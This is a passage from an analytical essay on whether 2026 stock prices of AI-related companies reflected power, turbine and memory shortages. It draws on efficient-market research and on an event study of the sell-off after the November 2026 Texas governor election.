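Data centres caused much of this. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to them $6.3 billion of the latest auction's costs and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). But the prices reflect more than scarcity. PJM changed its rules for rating power stations from 2025/26, the year of the big jump. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimates that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027 (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of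 Cold Air*).

The quantities are at least as informative as the prices. PJM (2026) announced in July that it was 6,831 MW short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard. Only 525 MW of what it bought, less than half of 1 per cent, came from new power stations or improvements to old ones. Nearly all the extra money therefore goes to the owners of capacity that PJM already had, which makes it close to a pure scarcity rent. In the simulation without the cap, a price 71 per cent higher brought in just 77 MW more. PJM warns that sellers might have made different offers if there had been no cap, and the auction took place only 23 months before the delivery year, which is too late to start building a large power station. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reports that Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy concluded that the system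 fails to bring new capacity online.

Hong writes in *PJM 2028/29 Auction Clears at Cap as Supply Shortfall Persists* that investors widely expected the auction price to reach the cap. In that sense, the record shortage of generating capacity was not news to them when PJM announced it.

Turbine buyers face a similar squeeze. By July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By November it expected to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of the year, more than five years' output even at the planned rate of 24 GW a year. It also expected its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026). This complicates the argument that physical limits protect investors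 from overbuilding. When turbines are more expensive, companies get less capacity for the same money, which makes a surplus less likely but does not improve the return on what they build.

An order book can exaggerate demand, however. DataCentreNews UK reported that at the end of the first quarter GE Vernova had 44 GW of firm orders and 56 GW of "slot reservations", which hold a customer's place in the queue. Customers turned 6 GW of reservations into orders during that quarter, but they could drop some of the rest in a downturn. Not every buyer is in the AI business, either. ServerNews puts data-centre operators at about a fifth of the company's roughly 100 gas-equipment customers.

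In the memory market, who pays for the shortage depends on contracts. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by 13 to 18 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but added that several American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that restrict further increases. Those companies have protected part of their profits, and the memory makers have given up part of their scarcity rent in exchange for dependable sales. An investor who applied the headline price rise to every buyer would underestimate these cloud companies' profits and overestimate the memory makers'.

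### Do power markets and share prices contradict each other?

Hans Royal, an energy analyst, argues in Compute Heat Rate's *The Bubble Bet* that investors value AI companies as if the build-out will happen, while electricity traders behave as if it will not. He writes that in most of the big American power markets, forward prices, which buyers and sellers agree today for power delivered later, reflect only ordinary growth in demand. If he is right, either AI companies' shares are too expensive or electricity for later delivery is too cheap.

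A contradiction of this kind would be valuable evidence, because it would show that one large group of professional traders had got AI badly wrong. Royal does not establish one. He gives no forward prices and leaves out the capacity auctions, where the effect of data centres is clear. His most striking comparison sets Nvidia's market value of $4.5 trillion against the yearly sales of the entire American wholesale power market, which it exceeds 18 to 22 times over. These figures measure different things, since a market value covers all of a company's future profits and the sales are for a single year. Nvidia's yearly sales, at the rate it forecast in August, are only about twice those of the power market, and that ratio is not contradictory.

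Royal also calculates that AI companies could afford to pay about $6,350 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a one-gigawatt data centre running constantly would spend $56 billion a year on electricity, more than the $42 billion that BCG says it costs to build. The true limit is probably much lower. Royal acknowledges that the most a buyer could afford is not a forecast of the price. As long as there is enough electricity to go round, the price depends on what it costs to generate a little more.

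The price of power matters little to the owner of an AI data centre. Monitoring Analytics (2026) puts the full cost of wholesale power in PJM at $114.50 per megawatt-hour for the first half of 2026, about $11 of it due to data centres' effect on the capacity auctions. At that price, a gigawatt used around the clock costs about $1 billion a year, against the $15 billion of revenue that BCG thinks the owner needs. If the price of power doubled, the owner would need 7 per cent more revenue. High share prices are therefore compatible with expensive electricity, and also with cheap electricity if generators expand or data centres use their own turbines instead of the grid.

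A forecast of a severe power shortage is hard to defend if forward prices are flat. If traders expected data centres to compete desperately for electricity in 2029, they would already be paying more for delivery that year. Flat prices would mean that traders expect either enough supply or fewer data centres. Only an expectation of fewer data centres would help the case against AI shares, and the forward price alone does not show which they expect.

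## Do markets absorb physical facts that anyone can look up?

AI share prices in October 2026 were consistent with investors having allowed for the shortages, but they do not prove that investors had done so. Researchers have studied how traders handled earlier physical facts, including frosts in Florida, a space shuttle explosion, droughts and birth rates. Traders did very well on some of these and badly on others.

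### How a neglected fact gets into a price

The invented company from earlier will make a single payment of $110 a share. Everyone expects the payment in one year, so the share costs $100. One trader reads a turbine maker's published delivery times, realises that the payment will come a year late, and works out that the share is worth only $91. The trader sells the shares short, which pushes the price down, and keeps selling until it reaches $91, because every sale above that price is profitable. A trader who sold 100,000 shares at an average of $95.50 and bought them back at $91 soon afterwards would make $450,000.

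Economists call this arbitrage, although strictly the word means a profit without risk, and this trader could still be wrong about the turbines. The price can end up right even if most shareholders never hear about the delivery times. If ten traders have read them, each will hurry to sell before the other nine, and the price may reach $91 within minutes. The process can break down when shares are hard to borrow or the trader runs out of money.

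Somebody has to read the public facts, though, and that costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that this creates a paradox. If prices reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would pay for it. But prices would then contain no information, and that couldn't last either, because the first person to do some research could make a great deal of money.

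Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a market settles at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough for traders to recoup the cost of research. In their model, traders can pay to learn one part of a share's return, θ, but the rest is unknowable. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which raises the price. The others try to infer θ from the price, but they can't do so exactly because the price also moves with the number of shares that happen to be for sale. As more traders pay, the price reveals more about θ, and paying becomes less worthwhile. The number of informed traders stops growing when their advantage only just covers the cost.

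For one set of assumptions about risk, the model gives an exact answer:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and θ, so the left-hand side is the proportion of the discoverable information that is missing from the price. The letter a stands for how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the discoverable part of the return divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If n is 1 and 2ac is 0.1, about 10.5 per cent of the discoverable information is missing from the price. Halving the cost of research reduces this to 5.1 per cent. The amount of random trading does not appear in the formula because more of it makes research more profitable, which attracts more researchers until the price is as informative as before.

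Suppose a fund spends $2 million a year on grid filings, satellite images and analysts to study them. If it holds $5 billion in AI shares, it recovers that cost by raising its yearly return by 0.04 percentage points. For published facts about very large companies, the paradox therefore allows only small pricing errors. Larger errors are possible for a switchgear maker worth $300 million, because few funds can own enough of it to justify the same research. Some information, such as how fast companies will find ways around the turbine queue, cannot be bought.

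### Orange juice, a space shuttle and a bomb

Florida oranges provided an unusually clean test. More than 98 per cent of American frozen concentrated orange juice came from the area around Orlando, so the weather there was the main influence on output, as Roll pointed out in *Orange Juice and Weather* (1984). The price of juice also does not affect the weather. Roll compared daily price changes in juice futures, which are contracts to buy juice later at a price agreed today, with errors in the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts.

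According to an Economics Network account, he found that price changes were related to later errors in the official weather forecast. A rise in the price of juice was a hint that the weather would turn out colder than forecast. Traders had apparently used the forecast and added knowledge of their own. Past errors did not predict later prices, so anyone who waited for the actual temperature was too late to profit.

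But temperature errors explained only between 1 and 4 per cent of the variation in juice prices, and later writers took this as a sign that prices move for no good reason. Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2003), in *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?*, disagreed. An orange grower does not care whether a December afternoon is at 80°F or 50°F. Oranges suffer only when it freezes, and then a few degrees matter enormously. Even an accurate forecast of frost can move the price when the frost arrives, because until then there was some chance of a mild night. (The invented share at $95.50 fell for the same reason when the company confirmed its delay.)

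In a model that allowed for all this, temperature explained about half of the price variation around freezing point. Two-thirds of the winter's variation fell on the 4.5 per cent of winter days with freezing temperatures. More than 40 per cent of the autumn's variation fell on the one day when the Department of Agriculture published its first crop forecast. But freezes and first crop forecasts together account for only 41 per cent of the variation over the whole year, and Baur and Orazem (1994), who studied the crop forecasts, could not attribute most price changes to news about supply.

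Tests of whether AI shares respond to news about power face the same difficulty. If memory is a tighter limit than power, a longer queue for turbines should hardly move Nvidia's shares, just as a cool afternoon does not move the price of juice. A forecaster who interpreted the lack of a reaction as complacency would repeat the mistake of the writers who expected juice prices to follow every change in temperature.

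The space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986. Morton Thiokol, Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell had built or serviced its main parts. A presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that the seals in Morton Thiokol's booster rockets had failed in the cold. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, found that traders seemed to have blamed Morton Thiokol by the end of the first day. Its shares fell by 11.86 per cent, while the other three companies' shares fell by between 2.1 and 3.3 per cent.

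The initial price falls were less specific to Morton Thiokol. Within half an hour of the explosion, Lockheed was down 5 per cent, Rockwell 6 per cent and Martin Marietta 8.5 per cent. The New York Stock Exchange had by then halted trading in Morton Thiokol because sellers far outnumbered buyers. When trading resumed, it was down 6 per cent, within the range of the others' earlier falls. The other three recovered much of their losses that afternoon, while Morton Thiokol kept falling.

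The blog post *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) objects that Morton Thiokol also depended more on NASA than the other companies did. NASA provided 18 per cent of its sales, against 9 to 12 per cent at the other three, and Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would account for a fall of about 4.5 per cent. The remaining 7 percentage points probably reflect investors blaming the company for the accident. Morton Thiokol lost $200 million in market value that day, roughly what the accident later cost it. About $57 million of that cost was for settlements, a forfeited payment and repairs done at no profit. The other $150 million is a guess at the profit it gave up when it stopped bidding for a NASA contract.

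How investors singled out Morton Thiokol is still unknown. The company's engineers had warned about the seals that morning, but the public did not know about the problem, and analysts at several brokers later called the fall in the shares an overreaction. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported sales by the company's insiders that day, and everyone who sold in the 13 minutes before the halt avoided a combined loss of only about $114,000. The episode is weak evidence about published facts, because the price quickly reflected either a few people's private knowledge or good guesses about which of four companies was to blame. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, a 1996 study, gives a more cautious estimate of the speed, concluding that investors identified Morton Thiokol within days.

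In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, wanted to know which metal the new hydrogen bomb used as fuel. His colleagues would not tell him. He found the producers of the likely metals in a government yearbook, asked a broker for their share prices, and noticed that only Lithium Corporation of America's had soared. RAND suppressed his paper, and no copy survives.

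Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study around the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 73 per cent in the two months before the test. They did not react to the explosion, which newspapers at first described as the test of an "atomic device". Two weeks later the New York Times reported that it had been a hydrogen bomb, and by 23 March the shares were 48 per cent above their pre-test price. Over 1954 they rose 461 per cent, against 61 to 64 per cent for three other metal producers and 43 per cent for the Dow Jones index.

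Newhard counts this as a success for efficient markets, but the evidence is mixed. The use of lithium was secret, so the early rise probably came from insiders or good guesses (Popular Science had speculated about lithium in 1952). The shares more than tripled between the test and the end of December, which seems slow if traders had understood the test in March. Some of that rise may instead reflect the company's fast growth, since its sales doubled in 1955.

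Alchian's memory is also unreliable. He recalled the share price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, but price records show it at $5.125 at the end of 1953. Economists also tell this story because the guess was right, and someone who had used the same method and picked the wrong metal would have had no story to tell.

### Old news, slow news and distant news

In November 1997 *Nature* published a study of Endostatin, a drug that had shrunk tumours in mice. Shares in EntreMed, the small company developing it, rose 28 per cent to $15.25, but by the following May they had slipped back to $12. Then the New York Times ran a Sunday article about the research. The shares touched $85 on the Monday and closed at $51.81, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. EntreMed's finance chief attributed the jump to publicity and said there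 were no new scientific findings.

Huberman and Regev (2001) made the episode a standard example of inattention. The shares kept closing above $30 for the next three weeks. Investors mispriced them either before or after the weekend, unless the publicity was itself valuable, perhaps by making it easier for EntreMed to raise money. If a share was worth $12 on the Friday, it was still worth about $12 on the Monday, and if it was worth over $30, investors had neglected a published scientific result for five months.

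Old news can also cause a panic. In September 2008 a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced on the internet, and readers thought the company had gone bankrupt again. Anyone could have checked the story, but the sellers acted before doing so. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, report that the shares fell by as much as 76 per cent in a few minutes before Nasdaq halted trading.

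Each of these episodes involves a single company, and it would be easy to collect a few odd cases. Cohen and Frazzini (2008), in *Economic Links and Predictable Returns*, looked for a pattern across the whole American market. Companies there have to name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales, so investors can look up who depends on whom. Cohen and Frazzini used these disclosures to identify 11,484 pairs of suppliers and customers between 1980 and 2004. Each month they ranked the suppliers by their customers' share returns in the previous month, then calculated the return from buying the top fifth and selling short the bottom fifth.

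A strategy of trading suppliers' shares on news about their customers earned about 1.55 per cent a month, or 18.6 per cent a year, after adjusting for common kinds of risk. If suppliers' prices had reflected the customers' news at once, that return should have been zero. A real trader would have made less, because the strategy replaces many of its holdings every month and each trade costs money.

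One of the pairs was Coastcast, which made golf club heads, and Callaway, which accounted for half of Coastcast's sales. In June 2001 Callaway warned that its profits would be about half what analysts expected, and its shares fell 30 per cent in two days. Coastcast's shares did not move, and the analysts who followed it did not change their forecasts. Coastcast's shares fell over the next two months, during which it reported a loss. An investor who sold them short on Callaway's news would have made 20 per cent.

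On average, a supplier's shares made about 60 per cent of their eventual move in the same month that the customer's shares moved, and the rest over the following six months. Large suppliers made 69 per cent of the move in the first month, and small ones only 35 per cent. Prices absorbed bad news more slowly than good news. The delayed reaction was weaker when more of the mutual funds holding the supplier's shares also held the customer's. This suggests that inattention caused the delay and that the strategy's profits were not simply payment for some hidden risk.

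Ali and Hirshleifer (2018), in *Shared Analyst Coverage*, instead linked companies that the same analysts followed, and found that a similar strategy was worth 1.68 per cent a month. The analysts were slow to allow for news about linked companies, especially when the links were complex or indirect.

Few facts are as public or as predictable as birth rates. A baby boom means more bicycles within a few years and more beer about two decades later. In *Demographics and Industry Returns*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2007) used the ages of people already alive to forecast demand for things like toys, life insurance and nursing homes. If investors had been using the same figures, the forecasts could not have predicted share returns. Forecasts of demand over the next few years did not predict returns, but forecasts for five to ten years ahead did.

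In an earlier version of the study, *Attention, Demographics, and the Stock Market*, DellaVigna and Pollet estimated that one extra percentage point of yearly growth in distant demand raised an industry's annual return by 5 to 10 percentage points. Trading on this pattern would have earned 5 to 7 per cent a year after adjusting for risk. They suggest this happens because investors react too little to information about the distant future, so a change eight years away becomes news to them a few years later, when it is closer but otherwise the same.

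Research on drought gives a similar result. Hong, Li and Xu (2019), in *Climate Risks and Market Efficiency*, ranked 31 countries by their long-term trend towards drought, using a standard published index. Food companies in the countries with the worst trends later had weaker profit growth and lower share returns. The lower returns, rather than the weaker profits, count against efficiency, because investors who had allowed for the trend would have paid less for the shares and their returns would not have suffered. This evidence is thinner than Cohen and Frazzini's because it covers only 31 countries and the trends change slowly.

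The closest precedent for the AI build-out is the British Railway Mania of the 1840s. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets*, argues that investors had reliable figures showing that there would be too little traffic to produce the profits they expected, but ignored them for several years, until the lines opened and the revenue did not come. Odlyzko knows in hindsight which of the figures in circulation turned out to be right. Even if his account is correct, the neglected facts concerned demand. The case therefore supports Storm's doubts about AI revenue much better than his argument that the data centres will take too long to build, since more delays would have left the railways' shareholders better off.

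### How data centre limits compare

Traders do best when they soon find out whether they were right. A trader in orange juice knows by the morning, while an investor who bets on a drought trend may wait ten years and lose patience or clients before then. Investors get frequent but partial evidence about data centre limits, because Nvidia and the hyperscalers report every three months, GE Vernova publishes its order book, and PJM announces its auction results. But nobody will know until about 2030 whether the industry has built what it promised for that year. Prices therefore probably reflect the delays already reported better than the eventual size of the build-out.

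Few investors paid attention to Coastcast in June 2001, or to EntreMed before the New York Times did. Far more follow Nvidia and the American power shortage. But attention does not guarantee good judgement. EntreMed's price was probably furthest from its value on the day it drew the most attention. Investors who have read everything about the turbine queue could still be too optimistic about demand.

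The number of steps between a physical limit and a company's profits varies a lot. For example, a late transformer delays a data centre, its owner postpones an order for chips, and Nvidia then loses a sale. Ali and Hirshleifer's result suggests that investors will react more slowly to the late transformer than to Nvidia's own announcements.

Cohen and Frazzini's averages give a rough idea of how much slower. If news from a hyperscaler ought to lower a large supplier's shares by 10 per cent, about 6.9 points of the fall would come in the first month and 3.1 over the next six. For a small supplier, 3.5 points would come in the first month and 6.5 later. By October 2026, Morgan Stanley's November 2025 estimate of the power shortfall was nearly a year old, so even slow investors should have absorbed it. The bank's October estimate, which gave a much larger net shortfall, was recent enough that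 the shares of some small equipment makers may not have fully reflected it. Those companies sell what is scarce, so their shares might well have been too cheap.

The time horizon is a harder problem for the efficient-markets reply. Forecasters expect the shortages mostly between 2026 and 2030, soon enough that DellaVigna and Pollet's results give little reason to expect investors to neglect them. But share prices depend heavily on later profits. In the earlier calculation for Nvidia, at a required return of 10 per cent, profits in the first five years make up only a quarter of the share's value. The rest comes from profits after October 2031, when the new turbine and memory factories should long since have opened.

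Investors are more likely to have neglected public facts about those later years than facts about today's queue for turbines. Any neglected facts about those years would more likely point to a glut of computing than to a shortage.

### Has machine reading made prices quicker?

A trader who wanted to profit from Callaway's bad news had to find Callaway's name in Coastcast's filings and remember it when the news came out. A language model can now search the filings of thousands of companies for such links. This lowers c, the cost of information in Grossman and Stiglitz's formula, so prices should come to reflect more of the public record.

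In *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, Simonian (2026) agrees that the cost has fallen but doubts that this will improve prices. Models can review in minutes documents that used to take lawyers and analysts hours, but they also find patterns that aren't there. If most funds rely on similar models, they will make the same mistakes and trade on them at the same time, with few people left to take the other side. Simonian calls the resulting efficiency "brittle". He also thinks large funds may keep or even widen their advantage, because they can run their own models on private data.

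Simonian's argument is conceptual and does not show how much faster prices now move. Older figures give a faint hint that prices had begun to adjust faster. Before adjusting for risk, Cohen and Frazzini's strategy earned 1.96 per cent a month from 1981 to 1992 but 1.27 per cent from 1993 to 2004, a period when company filings moved online. Easier access to information may have caused the drop, but monthly returns vary so much that it could easily be due to chance. The data also end long before language models.

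Models have made public documents easier to read, but the hardest part of valuing the data centre limits is still learning facts that companies have not published. In August 2026 analysts had these models and still expected much slower growth from Nvidia than the company then forecast. Nvidia presumably knew things about its orders and supplies that it had not disclosed. A model also could not have found Amazon's stored racks in any public document before the press reported on them.

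Machine reading should help most with facts scattered across many documents. For example, a utility may announce that a substation is delayed, while a cloud company discloses elsewhere that it has leased the building next door. Until recently, an outsider who patiently matched such documents might have known something few investors did. That outsider now has to compete with software that can match them for every site in the country.

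## What did the sell-off after the November 2026 US elections show?

On 3 November 2026, Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt data centre construction. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent. Forecasters who had warned about permits could say they had been right. A defender of efficient markets could answer that prices fell because of an election result that nobody could have known in advance.

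Economists use event studies to settle arguments like this. These studies measure how prices move when a piece of news arrives, usually after subtracting the movement of the whole market. To judge whether the move was reasonable, a researcher also has to work out how much of the news investors already expected.

### What investors knew before the vote

Hinojosa had called in July for a temporary ban on new data centres. *Steve Weiss Says the Midterms Just Put a Lid on AI Spending* (Lange, 2026) reports that she also promised to end subsidies and tax breaks for large developers, and that candidates for governor in Georgia and Ohio made similar promises. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor she was trying to unseat, had paused grid connections in August. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) counts 41 ballot measures on slowing the construction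 of data centres. Investors who followed the news therefore knew before the election that data centres were unpopular.

Investors did not know who would win in Texas. Abbott led by 6 or 7 points in the summer, but by mid-October the race was close. Gooding (2026) reported in *Gina Hinojosa’s Chances of Beating Greg Abbott* that the last New York Times/Siena poll had Hinojosa ahead by 48 to 47 per cent, and AtlasIntel had her ahead by 49 to 48. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,215 voters gives a candidate little better than an even chance of winning, and no Democrat had won the governorship since 1990.

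By contrast, the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket still favoured Abbott on election day, although Hinojosa's chances had risen quickly (Ramirez (2026), *Prediction markets show a tightened race for Texas governor*). Polymarket correctly favoured the Democrat, James Talarico, in the Senate race on the same day, so its traders were not simply assuming that Texas always votes Republican (WBAP (2026), *Polymarket Saw Paxton’s Texas Defeat Coming*). The probability of a Hinojosa victory was therefore somewhat below a half, and the calculations below assume 40 per cent.

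### A rally, then a rout

Abbott conceded on election night, as WBAP's *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race As Abbott Concedes Governor Contest* (2026) reported, so American investors knew the result well before trading opened on Wednesday 4 November.

Technology shares as a group rose that Wednesday, although Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) refers to a "broad tech selloff". Closing prices in Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief* show the Nasdaq up 1.4 per cent and the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies, up 1.6 per cent. But some of the companies closest to data-centre construction fell heavily. Vistra, a Texan power producer, lost 13.8 per cent, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 12.9 per cent. Nvidia lost 3.2 per cent.

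The sell-off then reached Seoul, where the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell 9.4 and 7.6 per cent on Thursday, the first full trading day there after the result. Share indexes in Hong Kong, India and Australia, where AI matters less, rose 2.6 to 3.7 per cent, according to Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). Investors were evidently worried about AI in particular.

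American traders were still fairly calm when their own market opened on Thursday. At 9.36 am, six minutes into the session, the Associated Press reported the Nasdaq down only 1.1 per cent. American shares lost more than $2 trillion in value within the first hour. The Nasdaq closed down 5.5 per cent and the S&P 500 down 4.4 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026).

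| 2026 | Nasdaq Composite at close | Compared with election day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October (record) | 27,600 | +8.7% |
| 3 November (election day) | about 25,380 | |
| 4 November | 25,736 | +1.4% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | −4.2% |
| 12 November | 25,366 | −0.1% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | −4.7% |

The election-day figure is calculated from Wednesday's percentage rise, and Thursday's from the drop reported in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points in Tech Rout*. The October record and the 12 November figure come from Morningstar's *NASDAQ Composite Falls 0.39% to 25366.09* (2026). The news agency Xinhua reported the December close.

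Somebody who sold the Nasdaq short at the close on election day, 3 November, would have been 4.2 per cent ahead on Thursday, after the crash, but roughly level a week later, because the index had recovered. Prices then fell again. By 18 November the S&P 500 had dropped for five days in a row, its longest losing streak since June, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street sees its longest losing streak since June* (2026). Nvidia's strong results the evening before had given no sign that construction had stalled.

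### How large should the fall have been?

Suppose a share is worth $100 if there is no moratorium and $80 if there is one. Call the loss L, here $20, and the probability of a moratorium p, here 40 per cent. Before the vote, investors will pay $92:

- Already in the price: pL = 0.4 × $20 = $8.
- Removed when the moratorium becomes certain: (1 − p)L = 0.6 × $20 = $12.
- Regained if the moratorium becomes impossible: pL = $8.

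A short seller who knows only the odds has a 40 per cent chance of making $12 and a 60 per cent chance of losing $8, so the trade makes nothing on average. Like the invented share at $95.50, this one was correctly priced beforehand, even though it falls by 13 per cent if the moratorium goes ahead.

Estimating L for the real election is harder. Analysts at the bank UBS thought that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028. Steve Weiss, a CNBC commentator, said that Texas had 30 per cent of all projects. The two figures probably describe much of the same capacity, so multiplying or adding them would be a mistake. Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology shares, estimated that at least 10 per cent of planned AI data centres would disappear and that up to 20 per cent could face a much longer approval process (Oreskovic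 (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

An imaginary company owns only a stake in the planned American data centres and is worth $100 a share if they all open on time. As before, a two-year delay reduces a data centre's value by 17 per cent.

| What Hinojosa's victory leads to | Loss (L) | Fall on the result, if the odds were 40% | If the odds were 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
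| 30% of capacity opens two years late | $5.20 | $3.10 | $4.20 |
| 10% cancelled, 20% opens two years late | $13.50 | $8.10 | $10.80 |
| 30% cancelled | $30.00 | $18.00 | $24.00 |

UBS estimated how much capacity was at risk, not how much companies would cancel, so the bottom row is a very gloomy reading of its estimate. The victory also did not guarantee a moratorium. Ariana Salvatore of Morgan Stanley pointed out that Republicans still controlled the Texas legislature, which would limit what the new governor could do. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research replied that she would not need a new law, because Abbott's pause on grid connections had already frozen permits. If Johnson is right about the pause, some of the delay would have happened under Abbott too, and the election changed less than it seemed to.

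Nvidia's shares fell about 12 per cent over the two days. That is more than Ives's figures imply even for the imaginary company, and Nvidia is much less exposed. It sells chips all over the world, and a developer that cannot build in Texas may put the same chips in another state or country. The UBS estimate also covers only one year. In the earlier valuation at a 10 per cent required return, the profits of any one of the next five years are about 5 per cent of the share's value. Losing 30 per cent of 2028's profits for good would reduce that value by 1.5 per cent, even if all Nvidia's customers were American. With the odds already at 40 per cent before the result, the shares should have fallen by about 0.9 per cent.

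The total loss also looks too large. Johnson thought the Texas result could delay 13 gigawatts of planned capacity. At Huang's price of $60 billion a gigawatt, which covers the buildings and everything in them, building all of it would cost $780 billion. Thursday's fall wiped out $2.5 trillion, according to Morningstar's *Dow Jones Top Markets Headlines at 9 PM ET* (2026). More than a third of the day's fall in the S&P 500 reversed Wednesday's gain, but the rest is still about twice the $780 billion, and a delay would lose only a fraction of that sum.

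Investors may have been reacting to more than Texas. By Wednesday afternoon voters had approved 37 local measures against data centres, and UBS's Keith Parker noted that most voters in exit polls opposed new data centres in their own communities. If investors concluded that permits would be scarce across the country for a decade, a fall of 12 per cent is not excessive. However, nobody was taking bets on that broader outcome, so there is no p to put into the formula, and anyone can justify a fall of almost any size by choosing a large enough L.

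### Who lost and who didn't

The differences between companies are more informative than the indexes. The table combines Wednesday's closing prices with the falls that Reuters reported during Thursday's session. Since the market kept falling that afternoon, some of the final losses were probably larger.

| Company | Business | Wednesday | Thursday, during the day | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
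| CoreWeave | Neocloud | −9.9% | −12% | −21% |
| Applied Digital | Data-centre operator | −6.7% | more than −14% | about −20% |
| AMD | Chipmaker | +1.0% | −15% | −14% |
| Nvidia | Chipmaker | −3.2% | −9% | −12% |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | +3.2% | −2% | +1% |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | +6.1% | −2.5% | +3% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | +6.7% | −2% | +5% |

Three of the four hyperscalers were worth more after the crash than before the election, and they beat the S&P 500 on both days. This counts against the view that limits on building must bring down AI shares in general, because hyperscalers pay for most of the building. A moratorium would stop spending that many shareholders already thought wasteful, and it would make the companies' existing data centres scarcer. Some of Wednesday's gain may have had nothing to do with data centres, since Apple, which is not a big builder, rose 5.3 per cent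 that day.

Chipmakers have the opposite interest. Nvidia and AMD lose revenue when Microsoft spends less on data centres, and a shortage of sites does not raise the price of chips.

Power companies' shares fell by very different amounts. Vistra fell 13.8 per cent on Wednesday, which makes sense for a power producer based in Texas, because a power station can't be moved if its customers go to another state. Constellation Energy, another large electricity producer, fell only about 3 per cent on Thursday, less than the market. GE Vernova, which has a long order book and many customers outside AI, fell about 6 per cent.

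Shares in Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, which own sites with a power supply, all fell more than 14 per cent on Thursday. These falls are the hardest to explain, because a moratorium on new construction should make existing sites more valuable. Most of the companies' value probably lies in unfinished sites, which a moratorium could block and which they need to borrow to complete. IREN also had a separate problem, because Bloomberg News had reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects run by IREN, Nebius and Nscale.

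### Was it the election at all?

The Nasdaq lost about 8 per cent between its October record and election day, nearly twice its loss in the two days after the vote. Hinojosa's rising chances could account for a little of that, but other news was more important. The index fell 1.9 per cent on 14 October, when a report showed that inflation had accelerated (ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026)). It fell another 2.6 per cent on 22 October in what ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called "the latest shudder for AI stocks". Companies also reported disappointing earnings in late October, and Intel's shares were down more than 25 per cent on the morning of the 30th.

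Earnings also make the price moves on Thursday 5 November harder to interpret. Qualcomm was due to report its results after Wednesday's rally, before the sell-off on Thursday. It fell 11.2 per cent on Thursday and the chip designer Arm fell 11 per cent, and Gioino links the falls to weak technology earnings. An event study that attributed all of Thursday's losses to the election would include these falls. But weak results at Qualcomm don't explain why AMD fell 15 per cent two days after beating analysts' expectations.

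Higher interest rates lower the present value of distant profits and make borrowing more expensive, so the rise in American rates late in the summer is a good explanation for some of the autumn's losses. It is a poor explanation for Thursday's, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell slightly on Wednesday, to 4.89 per cent, and the Associated Press described yields as steady on Thursday morning. The Bank of England raised its rate on Thursday, but that is unlikely to be why Micron's shares fell 14 per cent.

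### Surprise, inattention or fear of lending?

Wednesday's price moves fit well with an efficient reaction to a surprise. The betting odds had favoured Abbott, but he lost. By the close, the shares that depended most on new American sites had fallen furthest, while shares in the companies that pay for those sites had risen. Traders distinguished between these companies within a day, much as they had singled out Morton Thiokol after the Challenger accident.

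It fits Thursday less well, because the result was by then more than a day old, though some new information had arrived. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said at a conference on Wednesday that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was now thinking about building abroad. Ives published his estimates on Thursday and said he expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. These statements could justify a further fall in Nvidia, but not easily one three times as large as Wednesday's, especially since a move abroad would preserve many of Nvidia's sales.

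Perhaps investors were slow to pay attention to public facts. Chip shares rose on election day, and Nvidia was among the best performers in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies (Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Bounces as Chips Lead AI Revival*), although the final polls had already put Hinojosa narrowly ahead. The next day, shares in the power and cooling companies fell, but shares in the chipmakers that would sell less if fewer data centres opened hardly moved. This resembles the delay that Cohen and Frazzini found between news about a customer and the fall in its supplier's shares.

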